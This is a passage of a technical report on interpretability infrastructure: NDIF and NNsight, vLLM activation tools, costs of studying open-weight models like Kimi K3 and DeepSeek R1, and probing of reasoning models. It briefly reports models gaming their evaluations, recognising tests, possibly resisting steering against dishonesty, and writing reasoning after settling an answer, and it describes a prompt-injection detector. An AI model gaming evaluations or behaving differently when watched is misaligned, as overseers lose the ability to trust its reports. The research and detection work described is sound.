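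Outsiders cannot train another dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4 from a new seed, or check whether a linear probe would have done better. If a closed developer let universities query its latents but withheld the activations, researchers would get the representation that usually did worse than a simple probe on known concepts, and they could not find out what it had missed.

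## The National Deep Inference Fabric: experiments run remotely on shared models

Checking a dictionary against raw activations requires a running copy of the model, which is expensive for the largest open-weight models. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, puts the practical limit for most academics at about 100 billion parameters. David Bau directs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that loads large models and lets many researchers run experiments on the same copy.

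A team at Northeastern University develops NDIF with a grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The hardware is at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. Researchers write experiments with NNsight, the team's free Python library, and send them to the server, which returns the results they asked for. They can read and change activations and compute gradients without having to store the model's weights.

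### Writing the experiment

The neuron experiment from the opening section, in which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B continue "The truth is the" with "lie", shows how this works. Its core takes three lines:

```python
with lm.trace(prompt, remote=True):
    mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    out = lm.output.save()
```

`lm` stands for the model and `mlp` for the last matrix in the MLP of layer 16. The input to that matrix is a vector of the MLP's 14,336 neuron activations. The second line selects the last token (`-1`) and sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 to 10. The third line marks the model's output to be saved.

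The setting `remote=True` sends the experiment to NDIF. Without it, the same code runs on the researcher's own machine, so they can develop an experiment on a small model and then run it on a large one. In plain PyTorch, the Python library NNsight is built on, the same intervention takes six lines. The researcher has to write a function that edits the vector, attach it at the right place in the model as a "hook", run the model and remove the hook.

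When Python reaches the second line, the model has not yet run, and `mlp.input` is only a placeholder for a future value. Each operation on a placeholder adds a step to a record that NNsight calls an intervention graph. The researcher's computer needs only the names and shapes of the model's parts, not the weights, so a laptop is enough to prepare an experiment on a model with 405 billion parameters. NNsight can also try the experiment on dummy values that have a shape but no contents, which catches many mistakes before anything reaches the server.

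### Getters and setters

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe a model's computation as a graph *C* = (*V*, *A*, *E*). The set *V* contains values, such as activation vectors, and *A* contains operations, such as matrix multiplications. The arrows in *E* connect each value to the operations that use it and each operation to the value it produces. A researcher's edit is a small graph of the same kind, with its own values *V*′ and operations *A*′, and two sets of arrows connect it to the model:

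$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

The arrows in 𝒢, called getters, carry values from the model into the edit, and those in 𝒮, called setters, carry edited values back. In the neuron experiment, a getter takes the vector of neuron activations to an operation that overwrites three entries. A setter then takes the altered vector to the matrix that would have received the original. Another getter copies the model's final output for the researcher, and it needs no setter because nothing is sent back to the model.

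The combined graph must not contain a loop. A researcher can't use a value from layer 20 to change layer 16 in the same run, because the value at layer 20 depends on layer 16. Reading the final output after changing layer 16 is allowed, since the output does not feed back into the change.

Activation patching uses the same parts. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran two prompts together, one asking which city the Colosseum is in and the other asking the same about the Louvre. A getter read the layer 5 residual stream at the last token of "Colosseum", and a setter replaced the residual stream at the last token of "Louvre" with it. The model then answered "Rome" to the question about the Louvre.

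An intervention graph can also include a backward pass, so researchers can use the gradient shortcut for patching. They can bundle many runs into one request, and later runs can use values from earlier ones. The paper includes sample code that trains a linear probe on Llama 3.1 405B this way and fits a small adapter to the 70B version. In both cases the new parameters stay on the server until training ends.

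### Running it on a split model

NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF, where it joins a queue for the requested model. If the model is too large for one GPU, NDIF splits it into shards, each holding a slice of the model's weights. The first shard passes the complete graph to the others, and they begin once all have it.

Splitting a model across GPUs can also split the vector that a researcher wants to edit. Llama 3.1 8B fits on one GPU, but suppose NDIF divided it among four. Each GPU would then hold 3,584 of the 14,336 neurons in layer 16. Neuron 394 would be on the first GPU, 5490 on the second and 8929 on the third, although the researcher's code treats them as entries in a single vector. NDIF therefore gathers the pieces into the full vector, applies the edit and splits the vector again before the model continues.

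At the end of the run, the first shard puts the saved values in storage and notifies the researcher's computer, which downloads them. The server discards everything else as soon as no remaining step needs it.

The size of the results depends on what the researcher chooses to save. The neuron experiment saves the model's scores for all 128,256 possible next tokens at each position, which takes about 1.3 megabytes for this short prompt. Picking the highest-scoring token on the server would reduce that to a single number. Saving the residual stream after each of the 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 4.1 megabytes per token, or 4.1 gigabytes for a prompt of 1,000 tokens.

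### How users share one copy

Ten researchers who each loaded their own copy of Llama 3.1 405B would need about 8.1 terabytes of GPU memory. On NDIF they can share one copy, which takes about 810 gigabytes, because experiments leave the model unchanged. NNsight uses hooks to attach the steps of the graph to the model and removes the hooks afterwards. Researchers who want to change the weights work on a copy of them, so their changes don't affect the next user.

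Garçon, Anthropic's internal system, lets researchers run arbitrary code inside the model process. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider this unsafe when users share a model, because one user's code could interfere with another's, so they say each Garçon user needs a separate copy of the model. An intervention graph is more restricted because it lists operations that the server carries out itself. NDIF also relies on Hugging Face, the site from which NNsight downloads the model's outline, to check that the model's developer has authorised the user.

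Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested a version in which users shared the loaded model but took turns running it. They planned to combine several users' prompts into one batch, with each graph accessing only its own part of the data. They described this design in 2025, and the software may have changed since.

Because users take turns, they wait longer as demand grows. The team simulated up to 100 simultaneous users, each requesting the output of a random layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, and response times became more variable. If each request occupied a model for two seconds, a researcher with 30 requests ahead of theirs would wait a minute.

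### Speed against a cluster job and against Petals

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with the usual alternative of getting time on a university cluster and loading the model there. They ran activation patching on 32 sentences of the "Mary and John" kind, using four H100 GPUs in each setup. The OPT models are an older open-weight family from Meta.

| Model | Own job: loading (s) | Own job: patching (s) | NDIF: setup (s) | NDIF: patching (s) |
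|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.87 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| OPT 13B | 5.97 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| OPT 66B | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.99 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 | 1.99 | 0.70 | 2.37 |

A single batch on OPT 66B took about 3.2 seconds in total on NDIF and 25.6 seconds as a cluster job, nearly all of the difference being due to NDIF skipping the loading step. The patching itself was slower on NDIF at every size, mostly because of communication with the server. Run locally, NNsight was about as fast as three other interpretability libraries, so the library itself does not appear to cause the delay.

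A researcher who loads the model once on their own GPUs and keeps using it will eventually finish sooner than one using NDIF. For OPT 66B that happens after about 27 batches, and for Llama 3.1 70B after about 114. Patching every layer of the Llama model at 15 token positions would take 1,200 batches, or about 41 minutes on the researcher's own GPUs and 47 on NDIF if nobody else is waiting. The difference is small, and NDIF's main advantage is that the researcher does not need the four H100s. The comparison leaves out the time researchers wait for a cluster job to start.

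Petals, an earlier system for sharing large models, distributes a model's layers across computers that users contribute. Researchers can change activations in a Petals model only by downloading them, editing them on their own machine and sending them back. The NDIF team tested both systems on a single GPU, with a connection of about 60 megabytes per second. The two systems performed about equally on ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching because it did the whole calculation on the server.

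For 32 prompts of 20 tokens each, in a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, the activations from one layer take up about 5.2 megabytes at 16-bit precision. Moving them in both directions at 60 megabytes per second takes about 0.17 seconds for each layer the researcher edits. NDIF can instead return just the 32 logit differences, which take up about a hundred bytes.

### Who can use it, and which models it hosts

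According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is free for research and education, but users need a US affiliation or a US collaborator. They create an account through CILogin, a login system for academic institutions. Researchers anywhere can use NNsight on their own hardware. People who do not program can run NDIF experiments in Workbench, a browser app.

A copy of NDIF's home page on another site lists one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40 GPUs each. It labels Llama 3.1 8B and 70B "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, "warm". A hot model is presumably already loaded, while a warm one has to be loaded when somebody requests it.

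This division makes sense given how much memory the models need. Eight H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes in total. Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 at 16-bit precision, and DeepSeek R1 needs about 670 at its released 8-bit precision. The H200 machine can therefore hold either model but not both, so a researcher who wants one may have to wait while the other is in use. NDIF does not appear to publish waiting times.

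The choice of models also changes. NDIF's beta site features Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B, and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. It also offers to load models on demand, including checkpoints saved during training. Those checkpoints could help studies like the OpenMOSS project on how concepts form, if the developer has published them.

NDIF hosts only open-weight models, although Bau hoped in 2024 that closed developers would eventually offer access through the same interface. The two largest models on its home page, from July 2024 and January 2025, are old by the standards of late 2026.

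The service also depends heavily on one public funder. The NSF funds NDIF's development through a grant, and the Delta cluster where NDIF runs is part of the NSF's computing programme. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that NDIF also uses resources from the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which supplies researchers with computing. NDIF lists a team of nine, including the five professors who lead the project. If the funding ended, the code would remain public and another institution could run it if it found the GPUs.

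### What researchers have used it for

NDIF's home page reports more than 110 published papers that use NDIF or NNsight. NNsight also runs on local hardware, so the count does not show how many of those papers needed the shared models. The project's 2026 poster abstract, *NDIF*, mentions research on how language models encode concepts across languages, represent what other people believe, and process sentences. It presents NDIF to neuroscientists as a way to record all the activity in an artificial network and disturb any part of it, which they cannot do in a living brain.

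*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) reports a European trial that shows in more detail how researchers use such a service. The team set up a server with NDIF's software at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany and gave 16 researchers, chosen from 29 applicants, free access from 12 May to 25 June 2025. The participants came from seven European countries, where many researchers could not use NDIF itself without an American collaborator.

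The server had eight GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output took five of them, an 8-billion-parameter version took two, and GPT-2 Small took one. The software could not put two models on the same GPU, so nearly all the memory on GPT-2 Small's GPU went unused, since the model's weights take up only about a quarter of a gigabyte.

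Use grew over the six weeks, reaching more than 700 requests in one day near the end. Participants most often used activation patching and the logit lens, a technique that shows which next token the model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. They worked mainly with GPT-2 and the 8B model, and occasionally with the 70B one.

The trial removed much of the difficulty of running large models, yet participants spent most of their time on smaller ones, including one that runs on a laptop. This is evidence against the idea that researchers study small models because large ones are too hard to run, but only weak evidence, because researchers usually try new software on a small model first and six weeks leaves little time for anything else.

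The participants also ran into problems. Downloading activations sometimes took up to 30 minutes, models froze, and some runs crashed when a model was spread over several GPUs. Half of the survey respondents thought the service had saved them 10% to 30% of their time, a third said 30% to 50%, and one person said more than 50%. These results are consistent with only six respondents, and Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants gave feedback.

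Heithoff and colleagues also tried running the software on an existing university supercomputer in Erlangen, which has AMD rather than Nvidia GPUs. Most of the model code worked after minor changes. The bigger obstacle was that supercomputers assign hardware to each job for a fixed period, but a shared service has to keep its models loaded all the time. Universities therefore can't easily turn their existing supercomputers into services like NDIF. At the end of the trial, the partner institutions agreed to keep the Ansbach server running for selected users, and the team was looking for funding and negotiating access to newer GPUs.

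### Jobs too large for a shared service

Some applicants to the European trial wanted to train sparse autoencoders, and participants later complained that the service had no built-in support for training dictionaries remotely. NNsight can train small components on the server, but training a full dictionary is a much larger job.

Suppose a university group wants to train a dictionary for one layer of Llama 3.1 405B on 8 billion tokens, as most Gemma Scope dictionaries were. Each activation is 16,384 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes at 16-bit precision, so the training data comes to 262 terabytes. Downloading it at 60 megabytes per second would take 51 days.

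Training the dictionary on the server would avoid the download, but the model would still have to process 8 billion tokens. This would take about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations, or 24 days on NDIF's eight H200s at 40% of their peak speed. No one else could use the machine during that time. NDIF is much better suited to testing an existing dictionary, which needs far fewer tokens.

Organisations with their own hardware can run such jobs themselves. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, collected 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. To do this, Goodfire modified an inference server, a program that companies use to run models for customers.

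### Reading activations at serving speed

Inference servers are much faster than the software most interpretability researchers use, partly because they prepare sequences of GPU operations in advance and replay each sequence as a unit. Python hooks cannot run during the replay. Several recent projects can read and change activations in vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, while keeping most of its speed.

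In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) present a plug-in they maintain at IBM. A researcher specifies what to record or change in a short configuration file, and the plug-in builds those steps into the prepared sequences. They report that this adds only a small delay. The plug-in has one tool for recording hidden states, one for recording the queries and keys used to compute attention, and one for steering the model.

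One use of the plug-in is to detect prompt injection, text in the input that tries to override the model's instructions. The configuration file for IBM's Granite 3.1 8B lists 41 attention heads in layers 6 to 19. The plug-in records their queries and keys, calculates how strongly they attend to the original instructions, and reports a score. A low score suggests that something else in the input has drawn the model's attention away. The plug-in can also estimate the chance that an AI agent's next action will follow an injected instruction, before the agent acts.

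*Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, by Schmitt-Ulms, describes a built-in feature, available since version 0.18.0, that exports vLLM's internal states. Ko and colleagues' statement that vLLM itself offers no access to these states is therefore no longer quite true. The feature is mainly meant to help train small draft models, which speed up a larger model by guessing its next tokens, so interpretability researchers benefit from work done for commercial reasons.

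Neuronpedia released interp-engine in August 2026. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes it as software built on vLLM that can read or change 34 standard points in a model, with the same names across different designs. In the developer's own benchmarks, it finished a task on DeepSeek V4 Flash about seven times as fast as Hugging Face's Transformers library, and had over 40 times the throughput for large models like this one. The team also compared results for more than 50 models with those from other tools and found several errors in the other tools, so some published activations may have been wrong because of the software used to collect them.

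These programs suit a laboratory that has enough GPUs to run the model and wants to process a lot of text. NNsight allows a wider range of experiments, including ones that need gradients, and works with other tools. For example, Neuronpedia reports that an open-source program for making attribution graphs can now use NNsight to run any model in the Transformers library, although researchers still have to supply the transcoders. The plug-in described in IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* works only on open-weight models, and outside users of the other programs are also limited to such models.

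The developers of another tool for vLLM built it partly because existing software was too slow for the largest open models or could not run them at all. Their post, *vLLM Lens*, cites a 2026 study by Read and colleagues as a reason to study such large models. Read and colleagues found that GLM-5 (about 750 billion parameters) gamed its evaluations and that Kimi K2.5 (a trillion parameters) could recognise when it was being tested. They did not find the same behaviour in smaller models.

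## Open-weight models near the frontier: DeepSeek, Kimi and others

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek R1. Anyone with enough hardware can read and change every activation in it. How much studying those activations can reveal about closed models such as Claude and GPT depends on how similar K3 is to them. Similarity in capabilities is the easiest to measure.

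### How far open models trail closed ones

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best model of any kind by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, computes the index by combining scores from many benchmarks into one number. To measure the lag for each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. In an earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, the lag was three months.

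"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. Epoch resampled its benchmark scores many times and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring the open model's central estimate to be higher raises the average lag to six months. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, had an ECI of 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, had 153.5. By the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release.

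Epoch gives two reasons why even this may be too favourable. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more to public ones. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the LessWrong forum, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may underrate open models, because testers often rent them from hosting companies, whose copies may perform worse than the original.

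The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured only cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts each, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

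The longer lag comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also seven months older. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

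Later results are less favourable to open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a cyber analysis from 16 October 2026 that puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. It also lists a September test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly that showed a lag of about seven months. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, they found it better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but well behind the leading American models. CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open model on cyber at its release, but still significantly weaker than the best closed ones.

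The gap also varies by task. Moonshot AI reports in its model card, *Kimi K3*, that K3 scores 93.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 92.6 for Claude Fable 5 and 94.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On CritPt, a test of research-level physics, K3 scores 23.4, Fable 28.6 and Sol 32.3. The developer's own comparisons suggest that K3 closely matches closed models on questions with short, checkable answers but trails them on harder research problems.

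A lag of half a year is tolerable for much interpretability research. Researchers can learn a lot about how a model does multi-step arithmetic or recognises a harmful request by studying one that performs like last winter's Claude. The lag matters more for studying behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in cyber ability it saw in April 2026 in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

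### What it takes to run one

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters on each token. All of them still have to be in memory because the next token may use different ones. The table shows the memory needed for the weights alone and the number of 80-gigabyte GPUs that would hold them.

| Model | Parameters | Used per token | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
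| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | all | 140 GB, 2 GPUs | 35 GB, 1 GPU |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | about 5 billion | 240 GB, 3 GPUs | 60 GB, 1 GPU |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 1,342 GB, 17 GPUs | 336 GB, 5 GPUs |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 5,600 GB, 70 GPUs | 1,400 GB, 18 GPUs |

Moonshot AI supplies K3's weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. Each block of 32 weights also shares an 8-bit scaling factor, which brings the total to about 1.49 terabytes. GPUs usually come eight to a server, so a laboratory would need three servers, or 24 GPUs. Renting them at $2.50 per GPU-hour, the price used earlier for Gemma Scope, would cost $60 an hour, or about $43,000 a month. At 16 bits per weight, K3 would need nine servers and cost three times as much.

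NDIF's eight H200s could not hold K3 even at 4 bits. A copy of the model card on Dell's section of Hugging Face lists a compatible server with Nvidia's newer B300 GPUs. Eight B300s have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, so a university could run the model on a single machine if it could afford one.

Computation is a much smaller obstacle than memory. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, so K3 needs only about 1.5 times as many operations as Llama 3.3 70B, although its weights need 40 times as much memory at the same precision. Processing 8 billion tokens, the amount used for most Gemma Scope dictionaries, would take about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 24 H100s would finish in two days, for about $2,900. Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters on every token, would need nearly four times as many operations.

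K3's activations are not especially large either. Its residual stream has 7,168 entries, twice as many as Gemma 2 9B's and fewer than half as many as Llama 3.1 405B's. A dictionary 32 times as wide would have about 229,000 latents and 3.3 billion parameters. Training it would take about 53 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU. Training on 8 billion tokens would take about 220 GPU-hours, so five extra GPUs could train the dictionary as fast as the 24 running the model produce activations.

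On these assumptions, a dictionary for one layer of K3 would cost about $3,500. Real programs rarely run a mixture-of-experts model across three servers that efficiently, but even at a quarter of the speed it would cost about $14,000, which a research grant could cover. A university would find it harder to get 29 GPUs with fast connections between them at once, along with people who can make the software work on them.

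### Reading a mixture-of-experts model

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same MLP in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer has many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and picks the highest. *MASCing* (2026), a study of steering such models, notes that some designs also include shared experts alongside the routed ones. K3 has 896 routed experts in a layer, of which the router picks 16, and two shared experts that process every token. Leaving out some details of K3's design, such a layer computes

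$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }16} g_i(h)\,E_i(h) \;+\; S_1(h) + S_2(h)$$

where *E*ᵢ is a routed expert, *g*ᵢ(*h*) is the weight that the router gives it, and *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the shared experts.

The output of a mixture-of-experts layer is still a single vector added to the residual stream, so a probe or sparse autoencoder on the residual stream works much as it does in an ordinary model. Analyzing the inside of the MLP is harder. Each routed expert in K3 has 3,072 neurons, which makes about 2.75 million per layer, and an average expert sees only one token in 56. Researchers might want 8 billion tokens per expert to train a separate dictionary for each, which would require running 448 billion tokens through the model. A transcoder for the whole layer avoids the need for separate dictionaries but has to imitate the router's choices as well as the experts.

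Routing also makes the gradient shortcut for activation patching unreliable. Suppose a simplified layer picks only one expert and gives it a weight of 1. The router scores expert A at 2.0 and expert B at 1.9. A adds 5 to the score of the correct answer, and B subtracts 3. If an intervention lowers A's router score by 0.2, the layer switches to B and the answer's score falls by 8. A very small change to A's router score would leave A in place, so the gradient with respect to that score is zero and the shortcut predicts no effect. In a layer that picks 16 experts, the error would usually be smaller, but the estimate would still leave out any change in which experts are picked, so measuring the effect correctly requires the full patch.

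*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) provides some evidence on how readable these models are. It tests how well probes distinguish true from false statements as models grow, and an appendix covers five mixture-of-experts models. With a million labels, the probe's error was 0.044 on Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, which has about 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. That error falls between the 0.028 and 0.089 that the trend for ordinary Qwen3.5 models predicts at 35 billion and 3 billion parameters, respectively.

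According to the appendix, such a model behaves like an ordinary one somewhat smaller than its total size. If error falls as a power of size between those two points, the equivalent ordinary model would have about 13 billion parameters, well under half the total. Only two of the five models had ordinary relatives for comparison, and the largest had 48 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for models with a trillion or more.

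*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) notes that K3's layers can read the residual streams of earlier layers through an attention score. Patching the stream at one depth therefore misses part of what the earlier layers pass on. If a layer in K3 draws 70% of its input from the layer before it and 30% from a much earlier one, patching only the previous layer's stream leaves the other 30% unchanged. A researcher who patched one layer of K3 and saw little change could wrongly conclude that the information was not there.

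K3's attention is also unusual, because only 24 of its 93 layers attend to individual earlier tokens. The other 69 condense the earlier text into a fixed-size summary, so they do not produce the table of token-to-token weights that many interpretability tools rely on. Methods developed on Llama or Gemma would need changes before they could trace how information moves through most of K3.

### What reduced precision does

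A 4-bit weight in MXFP4 has a sign and one of eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6), multiplied by a scale shared across its block. With a scale of 1, a weight of 2.4 becomes 2. Developers often train a model at high precision and let users compress it afterwards, so the compressed copy only approximates the original. K3 suits researchers better because Moonshot simulated the rounding during training, from supervised fine-tuning onwards. Moonshot meant people to use the 4-bit model, so researchers can study it without compromise.

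The rounding complicates gradients. A rounded number stays the same under small changes to the original and then jumps, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere, as it is for the thresholds in JumpReLU. K3 also rounds the inputs to its matrix multiplications to 8 bits, and a backward pass has to go through that rounding. The usual remedy is to compute the backward pass as if no rounding had taken place. Rounded weights cause less trouble, because a researcher who wants gradients with respect to activations can treat the weights as fixed numbers.

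The programs that run 4-bit models fastest often have no backward pass, so researchers may have to convert the weights to 16 bits. Converting all of K3 at once would take 5.6 terabytes of memory. A program could instead unpack one layer at a time, using about 60 gigabytes per layer, and discard each layer after use, but this would be slower.

Precision also affects which dictionary latents fire. Rounding can push a latent's score across its threshold, so latents trained on 16-bit activations could fire somewhat differently on the 4-bit model that most people run. Researchers can easily measure this effect in K3 by running the same text at both precisions and counting the latents that switch on or off, but only if they have enough memory to run both.

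### Dictionaries for Llama 70B and DeepSeek R1

The best-known public dictionaries for models above 70 billion parameters come from Goodfire. In January 2025, Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* introduced one dictionary for each model. The larger model's dictionary reads the residual stream at layer 50 of 80 and averages 121 active latents per token. The release built on earlier work in which Goodfire trained on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

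Goodfire tested the dictionaries partly by steering the model toward behaviours such as talking like a pirate or sounding anxious. The prompts ranged from greetings to factual questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each response from 0 to 10. The announcement does not include the scores, so outsiders would have to repeat the tests to compare these dictionaries with Gemma Scope or Llama Scope.

A few months later, Goodfire released two dictionaries for DeepSeek R1. It trained one on its own reasoning dataset and the other on worked mathematics from OpenR1-Math. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes them as the first public dictionaries for a true reasoning model or for any model of that size. The latents included one for backtracking, where the model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another.

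Goodfire could not steer R1 from the first token and had to wait until after the model's usual opening. More than 95% of R1's English reasoning texts begin with "Okay,", usually followed by a restatement of the question. Goodfire's researchers suggest that the phrase was so common in training that the model treats it as part of the prompt. They also saw unusually strong activations at the end of the opening, whereas other models have them at the very start of a response.

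Goodfire saw the other oddity when it increased the steering strength. Most models become fixated on the steered concept and then incoherent. With some latents, R1 returned to its original behaviour before becoming incoherent. Goodfire hypothesises that reasoning training teaches a model to detect and correct its own confusion. The evidence is a few examples that the company had not studied systematically, and the post reports no comparison with random directions of the same length. If the effect is real, it would matter for safety, because a model might resist steering meant to suppress dishonest behaviour.

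In its release card, *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, Goodfire acknowledges that most independent researchers would struggle to run R1, so the company also published databases of the passages on which each latent fires most strongly. Anyone can use these to judge whether a latent's label fits, but testing what the latent causes still requires the model. Goodfire initially uploaded the wrong file for one of the dictionaries and replaced it on 17 April.

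### Probing the reasoning of R1 and gpt-oss-120b

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked whether R1 (the May 2025 version) and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, are still working out an answer as they write their reasoning or have already settled on one. They used probes to find when the final answer becomes readable from each model's activations.

The team took multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU test, and from GPQA Diamond, which is harder. They recorded activations at every layer and every token. R1 has 61 layers and a residual stream of 7,168 entries, so each token takes up about 0.9 megabytes at 16 bits. With 5,280 MMLU questions and an average of 1,000 tokens per response, the recordings would fill about 4.6 terabytes. Projects that need less detail can save space with tools such as the vLLM plug-in by Ko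 and colleagues, which can reduce each layer's record to an average.

Ordinary linear probes performed close to chance, because no single token reliably carries the answer. Boppana and colleagues therefore used attention probes, which learn which tokens to read. In their simplest form, such a probe computes

$$a_t = \frac{e^{q^\top h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q^\top h_s}}, \qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W \sum_t a_t h_t\Big)$$

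Here *h*ₜ is the activation at token *t*, and training sets the vector *q* and the matrix *W*. Tokens whose activations match *q* more closely get a larger weight *a*ₜ in the average, and *W* turns the average into probabilities for the four answers.

They compared the probe with two other methods. In forced answering, they cut R1's reasoning off partway and made it answer immediately. In the other, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to read the unfinished reasoning and identify whether R1 had settled on an answer, and which one. On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted R1's final answer early in the reasoning, long before Gemini could find it in the text. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods improved together as the reasoning progressed.

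Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the text reader's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. A value near zero means that further reasoning helped both equally. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, the contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker, at 0.435 and 0.227. On easy questions, then, much of the visible reasoning comes after the answer is already available inside the model. Stopping once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy.

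The gap exists partly because the text reader could abstain until the reasoning showed an answer. But forced answering gave results that agreed with the probes, so the probes were probably not just working out the answers themselves. The study also found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred mostly in responses where the probe's confidence shifted a lot, so these seem to reflect real uncertainty.

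The MMLU analysis gave different results on smaller models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. In R1, the probe reached high accuracy quickly and then levelled off. In the versions with 7 to 32 billion parameters, its accuracy stayed flat until late in the reasoning, then rose. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, it started near chance. This is the most relevant finding for the choice of model, because a researcher who had studied only the smaller versions would have concluded that the answer forms late and that the reasoning text is a fairly reliable guide to how it forms.

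Such substitutions are common. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) aims to explain how DeepSeek-R1 reasons but analyzes the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) uses four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, including the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Steering may work similarly in a larger model, but R1's odd response to strong steering is a reason to test whether it does.

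Companies are prominent in the work on the largest models. Goodfire made all three of the dictionaries described above, and *Reasoning Theater* has eight authors, seven at Goodfire and one at Harvard. This pattern is what one would expect from the hardware costs. Goodfire also credits its R1 dictionaries to inference and training software it built itself, and few university groups have the engineers to do the same. However, a handful of projects can't establish how the whole field divides between universities and companies, and NDIF has made models such as Llama 3.1 405B available to academics.

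### Why similar scores need not mean similar internals

Even a model that matched Claude on every benchmark could produce its answers differently. Suppose one layer of a model outputs the vector *h* and the next layer multiplies it by a matrix *M*. A second model could output *Rh* instead, where *R* is any rotation, and use *MR*⁻¹ in the next layer. The rotations cancel:

$$(M R^{-1})(R h) = M h$$

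The two models give identical outputs on every input, so no black-box test can distinguish them, but their activations differ. If *R* is a quarter turn, the activation (3, 1) in the first model becomes (−1, 3) in the second. A probe that reads the first entry gets 3 from the first model and −1 from the second.

This difference is mild, since rotating the probe the same way would fix it. Two models can also use entirely different methods. Developers use different training text and procedures, and closed developers publish little about either. Closed developers also do not disclose their architectures in detail, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude or GPT has anything like K3's links between distant layers.

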